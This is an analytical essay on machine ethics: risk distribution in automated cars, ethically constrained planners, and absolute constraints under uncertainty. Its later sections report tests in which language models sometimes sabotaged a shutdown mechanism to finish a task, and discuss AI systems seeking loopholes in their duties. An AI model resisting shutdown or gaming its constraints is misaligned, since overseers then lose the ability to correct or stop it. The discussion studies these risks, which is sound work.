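Some critics think designers should stop discussing cars that must choose whom to kill. The Ethics Commission observes that existing technology could not assess the results of a crash as reliably as textbook cases assume. Geisslinger and colleagues prefer to ask who should bear how much risk, because this question arises throughout ordinary driving. They cite the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert report that treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

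Others see dilemmas as a way to find the right principles. In the Moral Machine, an online survey, Awad and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare. They suggested that the strongest preferences could serve as building blocks for machine ethics. A dilemma removes uncertainty, as an experiment holds other factors constant, so it can reveal whether people think the number of people or their age should matter. But preferences about deaths that are certain may not carry over to small differences in risk.

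The two questions are closely connected, however. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that a car distributes risk when it chooses how much distance to keep from a cyclist or a truck. Suppose a lane position shifts a one in 100 million chance of death from the passenger to the cyclist each time a car passes one. Over a billion passes, about ten more cyclists and ten fewer passengers will die. No single car faced a dilemma, but whoever chose the lane position still needs a justification that cyclists could accept.

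Geisslinger and colleagues' formula also resolves the dilemmas it is supposed to replace. If an empty driverless taxi is certain to kill either three pedestrians or one, the worst harm is the same in both cases. Three of the six pairs of pedestrians face unequal risks whichever way the taxi goes, so the equality terms are the same too. The average risk is 0.75 if it hits the three and 0.25 if it hits the one, so the taxi hits the one. Any positive weight on the average therefore produces the offsetting that the Ethics Commission was unwilling to approve.

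### Testing public preferences against ethical theories

Somebody still has to choose the weights and the cap. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to settle them and plan to study what users prefer. They also suggest individuals might choose their own settings. That would be reasonable for settings that affect comfort, but a passenger has no authority to raise the limit on how much danger a cyclist must accept.

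In 2021, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane proposed "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", a way to use public opinion without simply obeying it. The method starts from public preferences found by the Moral Machine. A group that includes politicians, lawyers, scientists, doctors, ethicists and ordinary citizens discards the preferences that seem to express prejudice. The group then checks the rest against three ethical theories and proposes a policy. Savulescu and colleagues start with the public because, they argue, nobody has access to agreed moral truths about these cases and laws in a democracy need public support.

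The filtering matters because the survey's respondents also preferred to save people of high social status. In the survey's southern group of countries, which includes Central and South America, this preference was almost as strong as the preference for saving the young. The survey did not test whether people would favour their own relatives or ethnic group, although smaller studies have found such preferences.

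| Public preference | Utilitarian | Kantian | Contractualist | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save humans before animals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Save more lives | Yes | No | Yes | Accept |
| Save the young | Yes | No | Yes | Study further |
| Save women before men | No | No | No | Reject |

The contractualist answers come from asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. This resembles the Ethics Commission's argument that a program can be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims are.

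The proposal to save more lives follows two of the three theories and overrides the third. If the Kantian objection describes a right, agreement between the other two theories does not answer it. The group would still have to explain why the objection fails or where it stops applying. The objection may be weaker than it appears in the table, since Wright, who also starts from Kant, allows a legislature to decide the case of five pedestrians and a motorcyclist either way.

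Critics object that the method leaves out virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. One suggestion is to replace contractualism with virtue ethics, because Kantian ethics already represents duty-based theories. A virtuous person would probably approve of saving humans and more lives, but might hesitate to favour the young. The change would therefore make little difference to the policy, and it would remove the theory best suited to rules that people choose before they know who will be harmed.

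The other, more serious objection is that the method reaches only a narrow equilibrium, because it leaves out scientific findings and existing law. Anyone using a wider version would have to consider the German ban on choosing by age before recommending that cars save the young. They could also use evidence about how cars crash. If cars can rarely distinguish a child from a short adult in time, a rule that favours children would protect few of them and would sometimes endanger an adult by mistake.

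## Maximising reward within moral constraints

Whatever rules a committee proposes for automated cars, engineers have to build them into a planner that makes a series of choices with uncertain results. They usually model this planning problem as a Markov decision process.

### A robot with three states

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. The next state depends only on the present state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, which is below 1.

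Suppose a delivery robot can be in a busy corridor, at its destination, or stopped after hitting someone. It starts in the corridor, where it can drive slowly or fast. If it drives slowly, it stops for anyone in the way and tries again.

| Action in the corridor | Delivers | Hits someone | Still in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The reward is 12 for a delivery and 0 for anything else, and γ is 0.8. The value V of a state is the discounted reward that the robot can expect from there, and the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

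V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Driving fast is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Driving slowly is worth V, where V = 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.8 × V, so V = 10. The planner therefore drives fast and hits someone one time in ten.

### Testing whole policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, leave the task in the reward and put the ethics in a separate test ρ, which every policy π either passes or fails. The planner then solves

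maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

They give two reasons for not simply changing the reward. Small changes to a reward can alter a robot's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, and with a single number the designer has to express moral concerns in the same units as the task. They also call Arkin's governor short-sighted because it checks one action at a time, whereas their test covers everything the policy might lead to.

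They turn three ethical theories into tests, all of them simplified.

| Theory | What the designer supplies | A policy passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command | A set of forbidden states | None of its actions has any chance of leading to a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each one, and a tolerance τ | The expected total of its penalties is at most τ |
| Virtue ethics | Records of how a moral exemplar behaved | Each of its actions is one the exemplar took in the same state |

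The planner represents each policy by the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of these counts, and the three tests are linear constraints on them, so the planner can find the policy with the highest reward that passes all three tests by solving a standard linear program.

If the designer of the delivery robot forbids collisions, the robot has to drive slowly, and the value of its best policy falls from 10.8 to 10. Svegliato and colleagues call the largest such loss in any state the price of morality. Here it is 0.8, or about 7%.

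### The price of morality in a simulated city

Svegliato and colleagues tried the tests on a simulated car making three journeys across a city. Each road had a 0.2 probability of heavy pedestrian traffic, and the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Without a test, the car took the shortest route and always exceeded the limit. The table gives the price of morality as a share of the car's value without a test.

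| Test | Setting | Price on each journey |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No speeding | 15%, 15%, 20% |
| Divine command | Also below the limit in heavy traffic | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16%, 17%, 24% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 8%, 7%, 19% |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 41%, 94%, 30% |

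Divine command theory and virtue ethics reduce reward by the same amount in two of the table's rows. The cautious exemplars drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest driving that the stricter list of forbidden states allows. The loss of reward therefore depends less on which theory the designer chooses than on the exemplars or forbidden states the designer specifies.

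The last row doesn't fit the published definition. Svegliato and colleagues describe the setting as adding exemplary journeys to the cautious ones. But an action passes if it appears in any exemplar's journey, so adding journeys should make the test easier to pass and reduce the reward lost to the moral constraint. Presumably the simulated car had to both be cautious and avoid those places.

The version of prima facie duties is also quite different from Ross's theory, in which a duty gives way only to a weightier duty. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road in light traffic. Driving at the limit there would neglect neither of its two duties, so it speeds only to save time. The tolerance lets the car neglect its duties for any reason, up to a set limit.

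Nobody measured what the pedestrians gained, so a designer could not tell from the task losses alone whether a 28% loss is worth accepting.

### When a penalty replaces the test

The delivery robot's designer could instead subtract a penalty w for hitting someone. Driving fast would then be worth 10.8 − 0.1w, and the robot would drive slowly whenever w exceeded 8. A penalty of 10 therefore has the same effect as forbidding collisions, much as a large enough penalty kept the hospital robot from shoving the bystander.

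The match can break when the rewards change. If the hospital raises the reward to 30 for an urgent delivery, driving slowly is worth 25 and driving fast is worth 27 − 0.1w. With w still at 10, driving fast is worth 26, so the robot drives fast, even though nobody decided that urgent deliveries justify hitting people. The test would still forbid driving fast. The designer can restore the match by raising the penalty above 20, but must check it again whenever the task changes.

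The penalty also has to grow as the risk shrinks. In the original task, if driving fast hit someone only one time in a thousand, w would have to exceed 1,988. No finite penalty is large enough for every possible risk, although banning every risk has problems of its own.

The penalty fails when the designer tolerates some collisions. Suppose the limit is an expected 0.05 collisions per delivery. The linear program then has the robot drive fast with probability 3/8 each time it faces the corridor, and this policy is worth 10.4 before any penalty. No penalty singles out this policy. The robot does best by always driving fast if the penalty is below 8, and by always driving slowly if it is above 8. At exactly 8, every mixture of the two scores 10 after the penalty, so the policy that meets the limit ties with all the others.

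The published method does not quite enforce the limit either. Svegliato and colleagues define the total penalty without discounting, but their linear program uses discounted counts, so a collision on a later attempt adds less to the total. The delivery robot's actual chance of hitting someone is about 0.055. The error is small but would grow on longer tasks with heavy discounting.

People in the corridor might also object to the random choice because the robot can always deliver without endangering anyone. It takes the risk only because its risk tolerance permits it. If people have a right not to be endangered for the sake of speed, the designer should set the tolerance to zero whenever a safe policy exists.

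The failure of penalties helps explain the results of a user study. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts with no experience in ethics to make a car follow two rules. The car could never speed in heavy traffic, and it could speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once on average. Each expert did this once by changing the reward and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance.

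All the policies the experts made with the duties met the rules, and no other policy that met the rules was better. Most of the policies they made by changing the reward either broke the rules or were slower than necessary. The experts took an average of 24 minutes with the duties and 45 minutes with the reward.

The study is small, and it tests a rule, "at most once on average", that a tolerance can express directly but a penalty cannot specify exactly. A complete ban on speeding would have been a fairer comparison, because a large enough penalty can have the same effect.

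### Including everyone affected

Divine commands and duties refer to other people only indirectly. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) extend the method to tests that explicitly include everyone whose welfare counts, called the moral community. They warn that the computation these tests require can grow exponentially with the size of the community. If each person can be in any of ten states, there are 10,000 possible combinations for four people and ten billion for ten.

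Their tests avoid this by modelling each person separately. For each one, the designer supplies the probability that the person is in a given state and the probability that the robot's move will change that state. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of people. With four others and about 100 states each, the planner produced a policy in under a second. However, the model may leave out effects that depend on several people at once, such as two people stepping back into the same doorway.

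The utilitarian test permits any action whose total value for everyone is within a tolerance of the best total. The Golden Rule test requires that no person's expected value fall by more than the tolerance. Suppose an action lowers the value for one driver by 10 points and raises it for each of twenty others by 1 point, while doing nothing leaves everyone as they were. With a tolerance of 5, the utilitarian test permits the action and the Golden Rule test forbids it. The Golden Rule test therefore gives each person something like a right against being made much worse off for the benefit of others.

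Nashed and colleagues tried the tests on a car with right of way where two lanes merge. The car could keep going or let someone in. At low tolerances, it always let others in under the utilitarian test, but only in some states under the Golden Rule test. When some states carried a risk of causing an accident, no policy passed the Golden Rule test at tolerances below 0.5. Some policy always passes the utilitarian test, because some action always has the highest total.

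These tests depend heavily on the robot's model of how its actions affect others. When the car's model was replaced with one that made every effect equally likely, both tests let the car keep going at any tolerance, so a robot can pass tests designed to protect people even if it cannot predict how it affects them.

### Constraints in deontic logic

Some rules concern the order of events and are hard to express as a list of states or penalties. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas describe a home care robot that has to give medication, help with a shower and make breakfast. The reward favours finishing quickly, but breakfast should usually follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days.

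They write such rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. A typical rule is

P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

The rule requires a probability of at least 0.85 that the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies this rule. In each state, it calculates the probability that the robot will avoid the hazard until it reaches the goal if it takes each possible action and then follows its current policy. It discards actions with a probability below 0.85 and switches to the best remaining action if that raises the expected reward. It stops when no single allowed switch would raise the expected reward.

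Improving a policy one state at a time eventually finds the best policy when there is no constraint, but with a constraint Makarova and Abbas claim only a local optimum, a policy that no single permitted switch can improve. Suppose a robot crosses a lobby and then a ward, and hurrying through either carries a 0.1 chance of a collision. Hurrying saves one minute in the lobby and five in the ward, and the robot must complete the trip without a collision with probability at least 0.85. If the algorithm first decides to hurry in the lobby, hurrying in the ward as well would lower the probability of a collision-free trip to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low. Slowing down in the lobby again would lose a minute, so the algorithm never reaches the better policy of hurrying only in the ward.

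The published algorithm seems to fail in this case because it checks the probability of success from the state where the switch happens, not from the start of the trip. Hurrying from the ward succeeds with probability 0.9 and passes the check, so the robot would hurry in both places and break the rule. Checking the probability from the start after every switch would fix this.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small problems, one with four states and one with six. On the smaller problem, it found the best policy for both rules they tried. On the larger one, it stopped at a worse policy both times, and for one rule it reached a value of 26.03 when the best possible was 78.71. Letting it sometimes choose a permitted action at random helped it move past such policies. For the rule about hazards, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

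The problems were small enough for the researchers to find the best policies by checking every possibility. The experiments therefore illustrate how the algorithm gets stuck, but they give little evidence of how often this would happen on a real robot.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also filters out actions that are likely to break a moral constraint. Separately from this filter, a neural network learns a policy for each duty to bring something about, and the agent follows that policy to fulfil the duty.

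### Obligations from "expected act utilitarianism"

Makarova and Abbas call their logic expected act utilitarianism, although it places limits on maximising. It belongs to a family of logics that analyse what agents "see to". In this logic, an agent ought to see to an outcome if that outcome holds under every action with the highest expected value. If all of a care robot's best actions leave the patient's door closed, for example, the robot ought to keep the door closed. The logic can express obligations because it derives them from a ranking of actions.

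That ranking can differ from the one behind the robot's task. Makarova and Abbas suppose that the obligations come from a second, hidden reward. The robot then maximises its task reward among the policies that are best by the hidden reward, so the hidden reward has lexical priority. This matches the constraint exactly only if the hidden reward gives every policy that obeys the rule the same top score, as Nozick's function of ones and zeros does.

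Nobody writes the hidden reward down, and it may not exist as a reward for individual steps. Makarova and Abbas cite proofs that a related logic has rules that no such reward can capture, and they suspect the same is true of their own logic. A designer could still score each complete course of events, but would have to state the rule to decide which ones deserve a high score.

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed the opposite approach, in which a robot learns what is ethical as part of the decision problem. They objected that a robot with fixed rules cannot reason about conditions its designers left out. This objection also applies to Makarova and Abbas's robot, which knows only the rules it has. But a robot that learns ethics within a single reward is subject to the limits of rewards, which some of the same researchers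 later helped to establish, as Makarova and Abbas point out.

### Can every moral theory become a ranking?

Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether the division between constraints and utility matters. To "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the highest-ranked one always matches the theory's verdicts. In 1993, James Dreier described a method for doing this, which counts whatever is relevant to an action under the theory, such as the fact that it breaks a promise, as part of the outcome. For an absolute constraint, Dreier gave the violation a "lexically prior" negative weight. This avoids the delivery robot's difficulty with ever larger penalties, but an ordinary reward is a single number and cannot represent such a weight. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for any plausible theory.

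Philosophers have different motives for consequentializing moral theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains. Some are drawn to the idea that people should bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer, and want to keep it without accepting utilitarianism's verdicts. Others want to show that consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories differ only in notation. Seth Lazar's motive is practical and closest to an engineer's, because he wants to apply decision theory to duties when the facts are uncertain.

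Rewriting a theory in terms of outcomes does not show that it was always about outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could equally "Kantianize" utilitarianism by claiming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. This would keep the theory's verdicts but change the reasons for them. If the delivery robot hits someone, the size of the penalty in its reward does not explain that person's complaint about being hit.

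In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that not every moral theory can be rewritten as a consequentialist one. Brown requires a consequentialist theory to have one complete ranking of possible worlds that is the same for everyone, and shows that three kinds of theory don't meet this requirement.

Side constraints can't be rewritten as a single ranking of outcomes for everyone to maximise, because they are agent-relative. Each agent should choose a world where someone else violates a right over one where they violate it themselves. Supporters of rewriting constraints this way reply that each agent can have a separate ranking. Brown answers that there is then no single good for everyone to maximise. This matters less to engineers, who can give each robot its own reward. But if one planner controls a whole fleet, its designer has to decide whether the robots count as one agent or many.

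Theories that permit any good enough outcome also fail. Suppose a theory permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. It permits the first two of three options worth 120, 100 and 80, and also the first two of three options worth 100, 80 and 60. The first verdict requires the option worth 100 to rank above the one worth 80, but the second requires them to tie. Nashed and colleagues' utilitarian test has the same structure, and it gives the same verdicts with a tolerance of 20.

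A defender could say that getting 80 when 120 was available is a different outcome from getting 80 when the most available was 100. A planner could do this, because a designer can set a separate reward for each action in each state. But the result would be another of the functions that Nozick called gimmicky, because the designer would need the verdicts before setting the rewards.

The remaining theories allow dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, so it always permits something. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes are faulty and driving slowly also carries a 0.02 chance of hitting someone. A planner that penalises collisions would still choose the higher-scoring speed, but one that forbids them would find no acceptable policy if the two speeds were the only actions available.

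Svegliato and colleagues say that developers should then reconsider the system's moral implications, and Nashed and colleagues count the possibility of such a failure as an advantage. The failure is useful before the hospital switches the robot on, because someone can repair the brakes or add the option of staying put, but it doesn't help if the brakes stop working when the robot is halfway down the corridor.

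## Absolute constraints and small risks

A planner that rejected every plan with any chance of injuring someone would reject every plan. The delivery robot with faulty brakes had a 0.02 chance of hitting someone even at its slower speed. Repairing the brakes would lower that chance but not to zero, because a visitor could still step out of a doorway too late for the robot to stop. Leaving the robot parked would not remove the risk either, because someone could trip over it.

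In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three ways an absolute constraint can handle uncertainty. It can forbid any act that might break it, which rules out almost everything. It can forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but few acts are, and a robot could drive at a crowd as long as everyone might jump clear. Or it can forbid acts whose risk of breaking it exceeds a set limit, as the risk caps for automated cars do.

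If violations carry an infinite penalty and every action has some chance of a violation, every action has an expected value of minus infinity, so the planner cannot rank a careful action above a reckless one. Strict lexical priority can rank them, but it always selects the action with the smallest risk of a violation, however much utility that sacrifices. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people who follow such a rule, "huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

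### Two skiers and a limit on risk

Jackson and Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that limits on risk lead to contradictory advice. In their example, two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. A moral theory permits killing deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing innocent people, and nobody is sure whether the skiers know what they are doing.

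Suppose the theory permits shooting when the risk of shooting an innocent person is below 0.05, and each of two skiers independently has a 0.04 chance of being innocent. The theory then permits each shot considered alone. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, so the theory forbids shooting both.

Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle. If each of two acts is acceptable whether or not the agent does the other, it should be acceptable to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as one where cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both detonates it.

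Robots run into this problem quickly because their planners divide a task into many steps. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.01 each carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. Every step is within a limit of 0.05, but the risk of the whole task is more than three times the limit. Dividing the task into smaller steps would make the limit easier to meet without making anyone safer.

### The act, the plan or the robot's working life

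Applying the limit to whole plans solves the problem of the twenty steps, but a robot carries out many plans. Suppose a hospital robot makes 100 trips a day for ten years, with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone on each trip. The chance of at least one injury over its 365,000 trips is about 0.31.

If the limit of 0.05 covered the robot's whole working life, the robot would reach it after about 51,000 trips, or 17 months, and have to stop, even though it was still as safe as on its first day. An identical new robot could then take over with a fresh allowance. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, objects to such a "moral risk budget" because it forbids one agent to take a risk that another may take, just because the first has used up more of its budget.

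The hospital could instead spread the budget evenly from the start, which would allow a risk of about one in seven million on each trip. For a fleet of a thousand robots sharing one budget, the limit per trip would be one in seven billion. Huemer raises the same difficulty about criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials. A limit on the total risk would therefore leave a large country without criminal courts.

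Tarsney argues that constraints apply to each choice separately, because a constraint against lying forbids a lie now even if it would save the speaker from telling five lies later. Shooting both skiers is then permissible because each shot is. But Jackson and Smith also imagine a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney counts this as two choices if the marksman could have shot them separately, and as one choice, which the limit forbids, if he could not. Tarsney admits that this result is extremely counterintuitive. It would also be awkward for robots, because a planner that reconsiders its route ten times a second may face thousands of choices on a single trip.

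It seems better to choose the unit of risk according to who makes the decision. The robot chooses how to make a trip, so its limit should cover that trip, while the hospital chooses to run the fleet for years and is responsible for the total risk. Across all those trips some injury is almost certain, so the hospital can only ask whether the expected number of injuries is acceptable given the benefits and the alternatives, such as porters with trolleys, who also bump into people. This means weighing harms against benefits, which an absolute constraint was supposed to rule out.

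### Limits for each person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith that constraints rest on the status of individual persons, not on sums of persons. Each skier faces a 0.04 chance of being shot while innocent, whatever happens to the other skier. No one faces the combined risk of 0.0784, so no one has an additional complaint about the pair of shots.

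This fits the idea that a right belongs to a particular person. If the hospital robot's risk falls evenly on 100,000 visitors, each faces a risk of less than four in a million over the ten years. The limit must still apply to each person's total risk. A nurse who was the person in danger on 50,000 of the trips would face a risk of almost 0.05.

Huemer objects that limits on the risk to each person permit terrible acts if the agent picks the victims at random. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Shooting the man exceeds the limit, but destroying a random city doesn't, because each resident of the ten cities has a 10% chance of death. The rule therefore favours destroying a city. A designer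 who limits the risk to each person needs to limit total harm as well.

Tarsney develops this worry through a chain of cases. In the first, someone is permitted to take a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each take such a risk, and it seems that one person may take all thousand, first on separate occasions and then by pressing a single button. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 0.99996. In the next case, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and in the last, the agent learns their names. Anyone who accepts every step has accepted killing ten known people to save 10,000.

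Someone who sets a risk limit for each person would probably stop once the names are known, since only then does anyone's risk rise from 0.01 to 1. Tarsney replies that the agent could then permissibly kill people as long as it avoided finding out who they were. A robot's designers could prevent it from finding out by leaving out a camera.

### Rounding before comparing

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a rule that keeps lexical priority without requiring the smallest possible risk. Each outcome has a deontic weight, which measures how seriously the agent breaks its duties in that outcome, so killing two people weighs twice as much as killing one. The agent calculates the expected deontic weight of each act and rounds it to the nearest multiple of a number n that depends on the context. It then chooses the act with the lowest rounded weight and breaks ties by unrounded expected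 value. Barrington calls the version without rounding expected lexicographic value maximisation.

Suppose that killing one person weighs 1, that n is 0.01, and that a death also counts as −100 points of value. The table shows how the rule chooses between two acts that each risk killing one person.

| Risks of the two acts | Rounded weights | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 and 0.0011 | 0 and 0 | Expected value |
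| 0.0049 and 0.0051 | 0 and 0.01 | Duty, in favour of the safer act |
| 0.0051 and 0.0149 | 0.01 and 0.01 | Expected value |

In the first row, the riskier act adds 0.0001 to the chance of a death. This subtracts 0.01 points, so any larger benefit justifies the risk. In the second row, the extra risk is 0.0002, and no benefit justifies it. In the third row, the extra risk is 49 times as great as in the second, yet a benefit of one point justifies it.

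Barrington welcomes such a boundary, because an agent that always let benefits justify extra risk would simply be maximising expected value. But rounding creates a boundary every 0.01, so which benefits can justify an extra risk depends on how high the risk already was. A robot also cannot measure its risks to within 0.0002, so sensor noise could determine whether a patient's needs count at all.

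Rounding the expected weight has advantages over the simpler policy of ignoring small probabilities. A one in a million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected weight of 0.01, which does not round to zero. The simpler policy also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In an example from Barrington's thesis, a commander who ignores probabilities below 0.003 is not allowed to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building full of civilians. If the missile could hit either of two buildings, with a chance of 0.002 each, she may ignore both risks. By the same logic, a robot that recorded which of fifty floor tiles a collision happened on could ignore a 0.1 chance of a collision.

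The thesis recommends a filter that discards every act whose expected violations exceed a limit, then picks the best remaining act. This filter has only one boundary, but the thesis doesn't say what to do when the filter discards every act. Rounding always gives the robot with faulty brakes an answer, because some option has the lowest rounded weight.

Jackson and Smith's problem returns if the agent rounds the risk of each act separately. If a trip has twenty steps, each with a risk of 0.004, every step's risk rounds to zero, although the whole trip has a weight of 0.08. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. This is sensible within a trip, but over the agent's working life the rule becomes Tarsney's risk budget.

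### Why an AI might need absolute constraints

Barrington gives four safety reasons for building such constraints into AI systems, without assuming that any moral rule is absolute. The first is that an AI's goals may be wrong. Suppose its designers think there is a one in 100 chance of a fault that would make it favour mass killing, and a one in a million chance of a situation where mass killing would be right. If the system proposes a mass killing, a fault is about 10,000 times as likely as a correct calculation, so a ban is very likely to improve its behaviour.

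This is a good argument for banning acts that are almost never right. It is weaker in the hospital corridor case, where the committee approved of a shove when the detour was dangerous enough, so a robot that proposes a shove under those conditions is probably working properly.

Second, an AI that maximised well-being and calculated correctly might still replace humanity if engineers could create beings that turned resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. Designers could try to prevent this by teaching the system that humans are worth more than any number of such beings. Barrington objects that a capable system might find evidence against a false belief, or draw further false conclusions from it. A duty not to wipe people out does not require a false belief, because the system can accept that the replacement would be better and still not carry it out.

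Constraints also make learning safer. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions that may not be best, and some of them would be disastrous even once. Practice in simulation helps, but no simulation matches the real world exactly. Constraints can rule out the most harmful actions with little loss, since the robot has almost nothing useful to learn from them.

Finally, a constraint could stop a system from resisting correction or shutdown. Earlier designers tried to make the system indifferent to whether anyone pressed its off switch, which is very hard to get right. Barrington's system may prefer to stay on, but it has a duty not to interfere with the switch and a duty to shut down when somebody presses it.

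### Not knowing and not looking

Barrington's rule conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which is part of standard decision theory. Under this principle, if someone should do an act supposing that some fact is true, and should also do it supposing that the fact is false, they should do it without knowing which. Barrington gives the example of Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her.

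Suppose that a 0.01 risk of killing rounds to zero. If enough lives are at stake, Ronnie should pull the trigger. If he knew that the first chamber was loaded, he must not, because the shot would certainly kill Amber. If he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to pull the trigger and frighten her. Barrington replies that this pattern makes sense to an absolutist, since only uncertainty keeps the risk low enough while leaving a chance of saving the others.

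That explains the verdict, but in practice the rule favours not looking. If Ronnie looks into the chamber, he will not shoot whatever he sees, and the others may die. A robot that followed the rule could have a reason to leave its camera off, so its designers would need to add a duty to check for people whenever checking is easy.

Defenders of expected value also argue that violating its principles can leave an agent with a worse outcome than it could have had. Barrington answers that absolutists do not judge acts only by their outcomes, so refusing a better outcome to keep a duty is not a failure by their standards.

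Others predict that an advanced AI would learn to drop its constraints because they reduce its reward. Barrington replies that this depends on how people train it. Trainers could penalise an AI for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. They could also train two modules, one that proposes acts and another that vetoes those that are too risky, much as Arkin's governor blocks attacks. The first module would then gain only by finding acts that the second allows, including any it allows because it underestimates their risk. Barrington accepts that such systems will look for loopholes in their duties, so the protection depends on how accurately the veto module estimates risk.

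### Utilities that never add up to enough

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar design by starting from the problem of shutdown. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any other amount. If a robot adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

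They propose two changes. First, the robot's preference about shutting down should depend on what the person has asked for, so that the robot has no fixed preference for being on or off. Second, evading an instruction should be infinitely worse than following it, which they represent with lexicographic utilities. For example, an option that scores 1 for obedience and 0 for the task beats one that scores 0 for obedience and 1,000,000 for the task.

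When outcomes are uncertain, the lexical ranking needs something like Barrington's rounding. Suppose a robot's radio has dead spots, and a long detour raises the chance that the robot will receive and obey a stop signal from 0.9990 to 0.9991. Under a strict ranking, the robot must take the detour on every trip, however many deliveries this delays. If it rounds both chances to the nearest 0.01, they are equal, and it can take the shorter route.

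### Rights that yield to large benefits

Huemer recommends giving up infinite weights. On the moderate view he prefers, a certain violation of a right has a large but finite weight W, measured by how much good it takes to outweigh it. A probability p of a violation then has the weight

p × W

Suppose killing an innocent person has a weight of 100 lives. Shooting one skier has a weight of 0.04 × 100 = 4 and saves ten people, so it is permissible. Shooting both has a weight of 8 and saves twenty, so it is also permissible, whether it takes one bullet or two. The contradiction disappears, and a long plan gets the same verdict however finely the planner divides it.

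W plays the same role as the collision penalty in the delivery robot's reward. Tarsney thinks this approach, developed by the philosopher Seth Lazar, gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. That seems too harsh, because with W at 100 lives, nobody may kill one person to save fifty, though a utilitarian would require it.

Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach proposed a compromise that puts a ceiling on the total value of benefits. If a killing counts as −10 million and the total can never exceed 1,000, no benefit justifies a risk of killing above one in 10,000. Barrington objects in a thesis that each extra benefit counts for less as the total nears the ceiling. If saving lives has its own ceiling, the head of a charity that is about to save five million people could value saving one more life at less than a dollar.

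### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Tarsney asks why a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise should be entirely acceptable when a 0.28 chance is strictly forbidden, and how anyone could find the line. Jackson and Smith press the same objection in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016). The objection concerns limits on risk, but critics can also ask why a robot may shove someone to gain 41 points but not 39.

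Tarsney's own answer derives a limit from a principle that almost everyone accepts, that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise ranks above everything else, and breaking one ranks below everything else. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

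| Chance of a result at least this good | Paint | Game |
|---|---|---|
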